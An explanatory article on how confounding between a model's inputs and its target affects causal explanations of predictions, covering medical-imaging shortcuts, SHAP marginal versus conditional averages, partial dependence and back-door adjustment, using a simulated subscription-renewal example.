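# Confounding between a model's inputs and the attribute it predicts, and how it affects causal explanations of the model

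## The prediction, the true attribute and the ways they can be connected

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes data about a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient has a disease or which digit someone wrote on a form. Engineers fit the function to past cases with known answers and then apply it to new ones. Many of these functions contain millions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting the numbers rarely shows why a particular input led to a particular output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for finding out. People mostly want these methods to explain what caused the output and what would have changed it.

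Two quantities can rise and fall together because one affects the other, or because some third thing affects both. Statisticians call the third thing a confounder, and speak of confounding when it produces a correlation that looks like an effect. A predictive model involves two causal systems. Inside the computer, the inputs produce the output. Outside it, the inputs and the property that the model is meant to predict have their own causes, and in most applications the inputs did not help produce that property. An input can therefore affect the prediction without affecting the property.

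### Terms

Suppose a model uses a chest scan to predict whether a patient has pneumonia. The input x is the scan, a grid of pixel values. The predictor h is the trained model, and its prediction ŷ = h(x) is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The true attribute, or target, y is whether the patient has pneumonia. The dataset contains a label that a person or program recorded for y, which may be wrong. Concepts, written z, are properties that people can name and that show in the scan, such as fluid in the lung. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the target is itself either one of these concepts or an effect of them.

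A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the usual criterion for drawing an arrow from A to B, which is that forcing A to take different values changes the likelihood of B, all else being equal. In the paper's example, a radiologist looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for further tests. The arrow runs from scan to decision because changing the scan may change the decision, but changing the decision doesn't change the scan.

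A structural causal model adds to the graph a distribution over the unobserved influences and, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes. One can use these functions to work out the result of an intervention, written do(x), which sets x from outside, removes the arrows into x and leaves every other function the same. A randomised drug trial is an intervention of this kind because chance, rather than anything about the patient, decides who gets the drug.

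P(y | x) is the distribution of y among the cases that happen to have the value x, while P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of y if someone gave every case that value. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with the known correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. A statistician may well be able to use the number of storks to predict the birth rate, but a politician can't use that predictor to find out whether increasing the number of storks would raise the birth rate.

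### Four arrangements

The graph contains the arrow x → ŷ whatever the world is like. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe this remark as seemingly trivial but include it because readers easily confuse the causal structure of an algorithm with that of the objects it describes. Only the part of the graph around y varies between applications.

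In the case of the scan, the disease comes first. Pneumonia fills air spaces in the lung, and the filled spaces show up as pale areas:

y → x → ŷ

Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction anticausal when the model infers a cause from its effect, and causal when it infers an effect from its cause. Their example of anticausal prediction is recognising a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) add in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that the label "7" summarises the many brain states that would lead someone to write a 7, and that the brain state, not the label, moves the hand. They call anticausal learning "ubiquitous in practice", which seems right for most recognition tasks. Predicting a neurological disease from a brain scan also fits this pattern. *Causality-aware counterfactual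 confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) treats the pixels as "symptoms" of the disease, like the tremor that an accelerometer records in a patient with Parkinson's.

Alternatively, the input and the target may share a cause c, with no arrow between them:

y ← c → x → ŷ

The hospital could be a shared cause, if "hospital" means everything that differs between two sites, including their patients. One hospital might admit sicker people and also stamp its scans differently. Shared causes and anticausal arrows often occur together. For example, in the brain-imaging graph in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment*, the disease affects the image, and a confounder such as age affects both.

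Sometimes the input does cause the target:

y ← x → ŷ

Schölkopf and colleagues mention the prediction of splicing, the cutting and rejoining of genetic transcripts in a cell, from the genome sequence. The sequence drives the splicing, so changing the sequence in a cell can change the outcome, whereas editing the letters in a computer file changes only the model's output. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the true features of an object from the values entered into the algorithm. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes the same distinction and notes that a model may ignore the column for a variable while the variable itself still affects the prediction through other variables that it influences and the model uses. For instance, a model could ignore a patient's recorded age and still respond to the effects of age on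 the lungs.

The last arrangement concerns the recorded label. Somebody looks at the scan and writes down what they see:

y → x → ŷ, and x → label

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its label by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. For the same images of skin lesions, the answer depends on which label is used. A biopsy result would not change, because the laboratory examines tissue, so the biopsy stands in for y and the task is anticausal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" on viewing the lesion could change, so the image causes that label and the task is causal prediction. The outlines that radiologists draw around brain tumours are also effects of the image, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce a way of drawing outlines, which may not match the anatomy.

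Mixed cases are common. A radiologist who writes a report may have seen the blood tests as well as the scan, in which case the disease also affects the label through a path that bypasses the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the disease and the recorded label separate nodes for reasons like this. They also divide the image into a part caused by the disease and a part caused by the patient's social or demographic group. This lets them represent, among other things, a labelling policy that differs between groups, as when a language model extracts diagnoses better from reports in some languages than in others.

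The data alone are usually not enough to determine which graph is right. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that with just two variables there are no conditional independences to test, and without further assumptions a model in either direction can fit. Knowing how the dataset was created settles the question. For language data, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that collectors record the causal direction, either for the whole dataset or for each pair of items. In a collection of translations, for example, they would mark which sentence is the original.

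### Observing an input and setting it

For the prediction, observing and setting come to the same thing:

P(ŷ | do(x)) = P(ŷ | x)

The input x and the prediction ŷ are not confounded, because h computes ŷ from x alone. Every case with the input x gets the output h(x), whether the scanner produced that input or someone typed it in. In a causal graph, confounding between x and ŷ would require a back-door path, which starts with an arrow into x and reaches ŷ without passing back through x. No such path exists, because the only arrow into ŷ comes from x. Rule 2 of the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for converting statements about interventions into statements about observations, therefore allows conditioning on x to replace intervening on x. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses this rule after deleting all arrows into a set of variables, which removes the back-door paths.

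The identity holds for the input as a whole but can fail for part of it. In a counterexample from Janzing and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time, and the prediction is h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the prediction is always 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as usual, the prediction is 1 only half the time, because h ignores x₂. The difference matters for feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley value, a common type of score, gives the unused feature x₂ a contribution of 0.25 if we compute it from observed conditional averages and 0 if we compute it from interventions.

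For the target, the result depends on the graph. In the anticausal arrangement the joint distribution is P(y) P(x | y). An intervention on x deletes the second factor, the one that describes how x comes about, and what remains is P(y). With a shared cause the joint distribution is P(c) P(y | c) P(x | c); the intervention deletes the last factor, and summing the rest over c again gives P(y). Hence in both arrangements

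P(y | do(x)) = P(y)

and it makes no difference which x one sets. If x causes y and the two share no other cause, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), just as for the prediction. A label that an annotator bases on the image alone follows that pattern as well.

For example, suppose that half of all patients are ill (y = 1), that the scan reduces to a single binary feature x (1 if there is a pale patch, 0 if not) which equals y with probability 0.9, and that the model is h(x) = x. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are ill, and 450 of these have the patch, as do 50 of the 500 healthy patients. So 450 of the 500 patients with a patch are ill, and P(y = 1 | x = 1) is 0.9. If someone then paints the patch onto all 1,000 scans, the model returns 1 every time, but only 500 of the patients are ill, so P(y = 1 | do(x = 1)) is 0.5.

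*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) introduces the terms "observational class" and "causal class", which help describe this gap. Images in the same observational class go with the same probability of some target behaviour, and images in the same causal class would lead to the same probability if an experimenter imposed them. With the disease as the target, the example has two observational classes, patch and no patch, but only one causal class.

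The disease can still cause the prediction. Intervening on y instead of x gives P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 1)) = 0.9 and P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 0)) = 0.1. Making a healthy person ill would therefore raise the chance of a positive prediction by 0.8, through its effect on the scan.

### A model that recognises the hospital

A model can predict a disease fairly accurately even if the disease has no effect on its output, because the two can share a cause. Suppose a patient is equally likely to come from hospital A or hospital B. At A, 80% of patients have the disease, compared with 20% at B. Each hospital leaves its own mark on its scans, and the model's output depends only on that mark, with ŷ = 1 for A and ŷ = 0 for B. The model is then right about 80% of the patients at each hospital. Among patients with the disease, 80% come from A and get a positive prediction, compared with 20% of healthy patients.

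But infecting a patient at B, or curing one at A, would not change the mark on the scan, so it would not change the prediction. P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 1)) and P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 0)) are therefore both 0.5, the share of patients who come from A.

For this model, the patch matches the disease in 80% of cases, compared with 90% for the earlier one.

| Quantity | Patch that the disease causes | Mark that the hospital leaves |
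|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(y = 1 given x = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(y = 1) after setting x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference in P(ŷ = 1) between ill and healthy patients | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Difference in P(ŷ = 1) between making patients ill and making them healthy | 0.6 | 0 |

The joint distribution of x, y and ŷ is identical in the two columns, so an analyst could not determine from any amount of data on these three variables whether the effect of the disease on the prediction is 0.6 or zero. Jones and Glocker point out more generally that for any dataset one can build opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Knowing each patient's hospital helps here, because every patient in hospital A gets ŷ = 1, ill or not, and every patient in B gets 0. The difference between ill and healthy patients therefore disappears when one compares patients from the same hospital.

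The example resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two sources.

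The pneumonia network, trained on the combined data, reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two sources combined. It reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone, 0.733 on NIH scans alone, and 0.815 on scans from a third source in Indiana. A good part of the 0.931 must therefore come from telling the hospitals apart. The network must also have used other information, because one that detected only the hospital, like the one in the example, would have scored about 0.5 within each hospital. That information may have included real signs of pneumonia. It may also have included another confounder, the department that took the image, since networks could identify the department within Mount Sinai and departments differ in how ill their patients are.

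Later work has found similar traces elsewhere. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers. From the numbers produced by one of these networks, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the medical centre with an accuracy of 0.993 and the type of cancer with an accuracy of only 0.83. The presence of information about the centre does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it, but de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours of the wrongly predicted type came from the same centre as the image in more than 95% of cases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*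 provides more indirect evidence. Models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals, as one would expect if they relied on marks of the source, although a change in the patients or equipment could also contribute.

### Two things that people call confounding

In the hospital example, the confounder is a common cause of x and y. It creates a correlation between the disease and the prediction, so an analyst who wants to measure the effect of the disease on the prediction has to compare patients from the same hospital.

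The term "confounding" is also used when y itself is the common cause of two or more concepts. Suppose that half the scans come from patients with pneumonia, and that pneumonia produces both a shadow and fluid in the scan. Each sign matches the disease status with probability 0.9, independently of the other given that status, and the model responds only to the shadow. Then 82% of the scans with fluid get a positive prediction (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 18% of the scans without. Painting fluid into the scans, or removing it, would leave the overall rate of positive predictions at 50%, but someone who saw only the 82% and 18% could easily conclude that fluid matters to the model.

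Here the analyst should compare patients with the same disease status. Among the ill, 90% get a positive prediction with or without fluid, so the apparent influence of fluid disappears. The same comparison would be useless for the hospital question, which is about the effect of the disease itself, because holding the disease constant leaves nothing to compare. When a paper reports confounding, it therefore helps to check which two variables are said to be confounded and by what. The term is used loosely. De Jong and colleagues, for example, apply it to image features, such as differences in staining, that reflect which medical centre an image came from.

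### The role of the training labels

The true attribute y also seems to cause the prediction ŷ through training, even if the scan shows nothing. The engineers chose h by fitting it to recorded labels, and those labels reflect y, at least roughly.

The labels did shape h, but they belong to past patients. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, separate two procedures that the objection runs together. The training procedure takes a dataset and a set of training options and returns a model. The prediction procedure takes a finished model and an input and returns a prediction. Drawn as a graph, the whole process is

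training labels → h → ŷ ← x

One can intervene on the model's input or on its training. Comparing h(x) with h(x′) means running the same model on a different input, which takes little compute. Comparing h(x) with h′(x), where h′ is the model that other training conditions would have produced, means training again from the start. Karimi and colleagues, who studied training options rather than labels, found that this took so much compute that they used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks instead.

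Retraining experiments show that the left-hand arrow is real. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from the two hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the network did better than the balanced one on scans from the two hospitals, but not on scans from Indiana. Jones and Glocker marked 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered labels, and compared them with classifiers trained on the original ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a patient's group was hard to recognise from the image (an AUC below 0.9), but when it was easier to recognise, the classifiers lost accuracy on the group with the false labels.

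These explain why training produced one function and not another. An explanation of a given model's predictions takes h as fixed, so the arrow from the labels has no further effect. A new patient's illness cannot change parameters that were set during training, even if the training set included an old scan of the same patient. The illness can affect the prediction only through x. In the hospital example, h depends on the mark because the mark was correlated with the disease in the training data, but a new patient at hospital A gets a positive prediction whether or not they are ill.

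## Subscription renewals: an input that moves the prediction but not the outcome

In the hospital example, the mark on the scan changed the prediction but had no effect on the disease. Few people would mistake such a mark for a cause of pneumonia. It is easier to mistake an input for a cause in business records, because many columns describe things that a company can change and that could well affect the outcome.

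Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that wants to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions. Their example, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, is part of the documentation of SHAP, a widely used software package for feature attribution. Because they wrote the code that generates the customer data, they can compare the attributions with each variable's true effect on renewal.

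### The simulated customers

The code generates ten variables for each customer but deletes two, product need and bugs faced, before training, so the model has eight inputs.

| Variable | How the code generates it |
|---|---|
| Sales calls | A random whole number from 0 to 4 |
| Interactions | Sales calls plus a random number of other contacts, 0.2 on average |
| Economy | A random number between 0 and 1 |
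| Last upgrade | Time since the last product upgrade, a random number between 0 and 20 |
| Product need (deleted) | Random, plus 0.1 for each sales call |
| Monthly usage | The share of days with some use, which tends to rise with product need |
| Discount | A fraction between 0 and 0.5, which tends to fall as product need rises |
| Ad spend | Monthly usage times a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, plus 1 if the last upgrade is below 2 and another 1 if it is below 1 |
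| Bugs faced (deleted) | A random count that averages twice the monthly usage |
| Bugs reported | Bugs faced times a fraction that rises with product need, rounded |

The probability of renewal is

P(y = 1) = σ(7 × [0.18 need + 0.08 usage + 0.1 economy + 0.05 discount + 0.05 (1 − bugs faced / 20) + 0.005 calls + 0.015 interactions + 0.1 / (upgrade / 4 + 0.25) + 0 × ad spend + noise − 0.45])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number inside σ is the log-odds of renewal. Ad spend has a coefficient of zero, and bugs reported does not appear at all, so neither has any effect on renewal. No input is an effect of renewal either. The graph therefore combines inputs that cause the target with inputs that merely share causes with it.

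Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. To find a variable's true effect, they fixed it at a series of values, reran the generator for each one and recorded the share of customers who renewed. Each intervention also changed everything downstream of the variable.

### Attributions compared with true effects

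Discount, ad spend and bugs reported had the largest average SHAP scores. None of the three matched its true effect on renewal.

Customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one slightly lowers the log-odds of renewal, by 0.0175. The pattern arises because customers who need the product more are much more likely to renew and also report more bugs. They use the product more, so they encounter more bugs, and they report a larger share of the bugs they find.

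The model's predictions fall as the discount grows, even though a 50% discount instead of none raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.175. In the story behind the simulation, sales staff give large discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the code, as need rises from −1 to 1, the average discount drops from about 31% to 19%, while the direct effect of need adds 2.52 to the log-odds. This effect outweighs the small benefit of the discount.

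Only monthly usage and the last upgrade affect ad spend, and the model has both columns, so no deleted variable is needed to explain it. But XGBoost uses regularisation, which penalises complicated models, and a single column that summarises two causes of renewal helps to keep a model simple. The trained model therefore gives higher predictions to customers with more ad spend. Dillon and colleagues note that nobody would find this result odd, whereas a company would surely hesitate to introduce bugs to keep its customers. The company might pay for advertisements before discovering that they don't affect renewals.

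The scores for sales calls have the right sign but are too small. Each extra call also adds an interaction, and XGBoost assigned most of the effect to the interactions column. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its scores were closer to the true effect.

Economy is the input whose SHAP scores follow its true effect well. Moving from the worst economy to the best adds 0.7 to the log-odds of renewal, which roughly doubles the odds. In the simulation, no other variable affects the economy, and the economy affects only renewal.

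These errors don't matter to a finance department that wants to forecast revenue. Customers who report bugs do renew more often, and a model that left out bug reports would predict less accurately. The errors become a problem when another department uses the scores to decide what to change.

### Shapley values

SHAP computes Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one customer's prediction and the average prediction.

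Let v(S) be the expected prediction when we fix only the features in the set S. Put the n features in some order and add them one at a time. Feature j contributes v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), where S is the set of features that came before it. This contribution depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! orders:

φⱼ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

With two features there are two orders, and

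φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The values of all features add up to h(x) − E[h(X)].

The formula leaves v open. A model needs a number for every input, so we have to put something in place of the features outside S, and the usual choice is to average over them. The conditional average uses the customers who share the fixed values:

v(S) = E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal average takes all customers, overwrites the features in S with the fixed values and leaves each customer's other features as they were:

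v(S) = E[h(x_S, X_rest)]

Suppose we fix ad spend at 2.5. In the simulation, only customers with a last-upgrade value below 1 can have ad spend that high, so the conditional average includes only them. The marginal average is taken with ad spend set to 2.5 for every customer, including those whose last upgrade was long ago.

### The argument for marginal averages

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average with a causal argument based on their distinction between true features and inputs, the values entered into the algorithm. Here, the amount the company spent on advertising to a customer is a true feature, and the figure in the ad spend column is an input. The two are normally equal.

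The true features can affect one another in any way. For example, more usage leads to more ad spend. The inputs do not affect one another, so if an analyst types a higher usage figure into a row, the ad spend figure in that row stays the same. The only cause of each input is the true feature it records, and the only causes of the prediction are the inputs.

Now suppose the analyst sets the inputs in S to x_S. This removes the arrows from the true features into those inputs and changes nothing else. The remaining inputs still record their true features, and the distribution of these has not changed. We should therefore average over the distribution that the remaining inputs have in the whole population, keeping any correlations among them:

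E[ŷ | do(x_S)] = E[h(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal average. To compute it, nobody needs to know how the true features affect one another.

A conditional average answers differently because the fixed values are evidence about the others. As an example, let usage and ad spend each be either high (1) or low (0). Each is high for half of the customers, and the two agree for 90% of them. The model uses only usage, so h(usage, ad spend) = usage. For a customer with high usage and high ad spend, the two averages give:

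| Quantity | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with usage fixed | 1 | 1 |
| v with ad spend fixed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| v with both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of usage | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of ad spend | 0.2 | 0 |

The two versions of v differ only in the row for ad spend. Of the customers with high ad spend, 90% have high usage, so their average prediction is 0.9. Setting everyone's ad spend to high leaves the average at 0.5, because the model doesn't use it. Ad spend therefore gets a credit of ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2 with the conditional average and 0 with the marginal one. If the two features always agreed, as in the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, the conditional average would split the credit equally between them.

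Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v with the conditional average. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal average, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average was the right quantity to begin with, and that estimating the conditional average more closely made SHAP worse. Practice has moved toward their view, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models made of decision trees, use the marginal average by default.

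Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated data and smartphone measurements of human movement. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the exact marginal Shapley value is that same product, so the comparison was circular. The main support for using marginal values is therefore the causal argument, not these experiments.

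That argument concerns only ŷ. The renewal model does use the ad spend column, so a positive marginal score for ad spend is correct because the company could raise the model's predictions by typing larger numbers into the column, although this would not change renewals.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, also treat the effect of an input on ŷ as an ordinary problem of causal estimation. They collect pairs of inputs and outputs and apply the methods epidemiologists use to estimate the effects of drugs on patients. These methods assume no unobserved confounders, and that every value of the input being studied can occur whatever the other variables are. The first assumption holds for a model whose inputs are all on record. The second fails for ad spend, since a value of 2.5 never occurs without a recent upgrade. An analyst who can run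 the model needs neither assumption, because they can set the inputs directly.

### The argument for conditional averages

Setting the inputs directly creates customers who could not exist. Only 5% of the simulated customers have a last upgrade below 1, so if we set ad spend to 2.5 in every row, at least 95% of the rows describe impossible customers. XGBoost's training data contained no such rows, so its outputs for them depend on where its trees happened to split. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds that using such rows can exaggerate the importance of correlated variables.

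Some variants draw each of the remaining features separately instead of copying them all from a real customer, which also breaks the correlations among them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this produces even more impossible inputs, yet the analysts in its study rated the resulting explanations as the clearest.

The objection matters more for some purposes than for others. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs is part of the function h, so someone looking for faults in h may want to know about it, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to understand the predictions real customers receive.

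Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right average depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people from a United States health survey. They left out body mass index (BMI). The marginal average gave BMI a score of zero, because the model doesn't use it. The conditional average gave BMI a positive share of the importance and the other features less, because BMI is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a company has removed a sensitive attribute such as race from its model, a conditional score can reveal that the predictions are still correlated with that attribute through other inputs. They concede that a simple check of the correlations could reveal this too.

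Their main example in favour of conditional scores comes from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. The Lasso may have kept the wrong gene from a group, and conditional scores give some of the credit to the others, which helps a biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory.

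Chen and colleagues, by contrast, considered loan applicants and found that marginal scores were better at identifying which inputs to change in order to lower the predicted risk of default. They recommend marginal averages for most uses, because most people who ask for an explanation want to know about the model.

In the gene simulation, genes cause the response and no hidden variable affects both, so the experiment does not show that conditional scores measure effects on y. The biologist could also take the simpler option of replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. When Chen and colleagues did this, the marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes. In the renewal data, a conditional average would repeat the error about discounts, because a large discount is evidence that a customer has little need for the product,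 and the average over customers with large discounts includes that evidence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the marginal average as showing how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to take another value, and the conditional average as showing how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. The two agree if the features are independent but can differ greatly if they are not. The paper advises anyone who publishes Shapley values to state which average they used. This advice also applies to scores of zero, because their meaning depends entirely on the choice of v (*Null importance*, 2026).

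*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) intervenes on the true features instead of the entries in the table. If the company makes another sales call, the number of interactions also rises, and both changes affect the prediction. Marginal averages miss the effect that goes through interactions. When two features only share a cause, setting one does not change the other, so the method gives the same values as the marginal average. The method needs a causal graph of the features, which the argument of Janzing and colleagues does not require. Its scores still describe the prediction, not the target. Data on the target do not remove the need for a graph, because scores computed from such data can credit a feature that has no association with the target, as *cc-Shapley* shows.

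### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

The marginal average is older than SHAP. In 2001 Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, one writes the same value of feature j into every row of the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = E[h(xⱼ, X_rest)]

This is v({j}) with the marginal average. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment, which statisticians use to estimate effects in the world from data that involve no experiment:

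E[y | do(xⱼ)] = Σ E[y | xⱼ, c] P(c)

The sum runs over the values c of a set of variables C. For each c, it compares cases with that value and weights the result by how common c is in the population. If C contains all the other inputs and h(x) equals E[y | x], the two formulas give the same number.

The adjustment is valid if C meets the back-door criterion, which requires that C contain no effects of feature j and block every back-door path from feature j to y. A variable in C blocks a path if it lies in the middle of a chain or is a common cause of its neighbours on the path. A collider, which is a variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it, blocks the path when left out of C, but including it can open the path. Adding a variable to C can therefore introduce confounding as well as remove it.

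A partial dependence plot thus always shows how setting an input changes the average prediction, and sometimes also shows how setting the corresponding true feature would change the outcome. Engineers choose a predictive model's columns for their predictive value, and nobody has checked that the other columns form a valid C for any particular feature.

Zhao and Hastie give a simple example of an input that changes the prediction but not the outcome. Suppose the hours a student studies determine the grade, apart from some noise. A teacher can use a regression to estimate the hours from the grade, and the plot of estimated hours against grade slopes upwards. Giving the student a few more points raises the estimate but not the hours studied. This is another case of anticausal prediction, with the hours as the target and the grade as the input.

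Zhao and Hastie also applied the causal reading to real data on housing prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other columns, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those columns block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the plots estimate the effect of pollution on prices. For three types of model, prices hardly responded to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they fell. Confounding by a variable missing from the data could also produce this drop, so Zhao and Hastie don't claim that it is causal.

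In the raw data, houses farther from the main employment centres cost more, but with the other columns held fixed, the model's predictions fell with distance, at least close to the city. Zhao and Hastie suggest that both results may be right. The raw comparison includes the effect of distance on other things buyers care about, such as crime. Holding the other columns fixed leaves only the direct effect. Sales calls and interactions have the same structure.

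### Conditions for reading an effect on the prediction as an effect on the outcome

The back-door criterion requires a causal graph, and in practice few people have one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, show that one can manage with less:

- all direct causes of y are among the inputs
- no input is an effect of y
- the model's output equals the true conditional probability of y given the inputs

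Under these conditions, changing one input while keeping the rest fixed changes the prediction by that feature's controlled direct effect on y, which is the effect of setting the feature while also holding the other causes of y in place. This is because every back-door path into y passes through another direct cause of y, and the model holds all of these fixed. Hidden variables bias the estimate only if they are themselves direct causes of y. In simulations that satisfied the conditions, Li and colleagues found that six ordinary types of predictive model estimated these effects about as accurately as five specialised causal methods.

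The conditions give only direct effects. A partial dependence plot shows a feature's total effect only if the model also excludes every column that the feature affects. Linear regression has the same problem, because its coefficients can represent different types of effect, or none. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) uses the causal graph to determine when a single coefficient has a causal meaning and when all of them do.

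The five features that Dillon and colleagues discuss show what happens when the conditions fail:

| Input | True effect on renewal | SHAP scores | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about right | None |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, too small | Interactions, an effect of sales calls, is also an input |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | The model departs from the true conditional probability |
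| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Product need is not an input |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Product need and bugs faced are not inputs |

The entry for ad spend attributes the error to the model rather than the data because, once we know a customer's usage and last upgrade, ad spend adds no information about renewal. A model that gave the exact conditional probability would not use ad spend, so the marginal score for ad spend would be zero. More data and less regularisation should therefore shrink the error. They would not help with discounts, because the exact conditional probability is itself misleading there. Without product need as an input, even a perfect predictor would give lower predictions to customers with larger discounts.

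One condition holds throughout. Renewal comes last, so no input is an effect of it. In a medical scan it would fail immediately.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine how to interpret a feature's non-zero effect on the prediction when some direct causes of y are missing from the inputs. If there are no hidden variables, the inputs include no effects of y, and the model is accurate, changing a feature changes the prediction on average if and only if the feature is a direct cause of y. If some direct causes are hidden, changing a feature can also change the prediction because the feature is an effect of a hidden cause (a "proxy") or a cause of one (an "activator"). They accept both as substitutes for the hidden cause. They report that false positives can also occur, but that the type a simple independence test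 cannot remove was rare in their experiments.

Bugs reported is a proxy in this sense, for both product need and bugs faced. It therefore counts as a correct detection, and the company learns from it that something about these customers matters. But product need raises renewal while bugs faced lowers it, and the score combines both effects. Anyone who read the score as the effect of bugs would get the sign wrong. Finding a proxy can help the company decide what to investigate, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to change.

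### Double machine learning

When the data contain all the confounders, one can estimate the effect on y directly instead of explaining the predictor. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which for ad spend works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same variables.
3. Subtract each prediction from the true value and test whether what remains of ad spend predicts what remains of renewal.

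The first two steps remove what the confounders explain. If ad spend affects renewal, customers with more ad spend than expected from their usage and last upgrade should also renew more often than expected. The method needs some variation in ad spend that the confounders cannot predict, which the simulation provides through the random factor between 0.90 and 0.99.

With the other seven inputs as controls, the method found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (P = 0.85), so the eight columns were enough to avoid the mistake about advertising. XGBoost made that mistake because it was trained to predict accurately, and ad spend was a convenient summary for that purpose.

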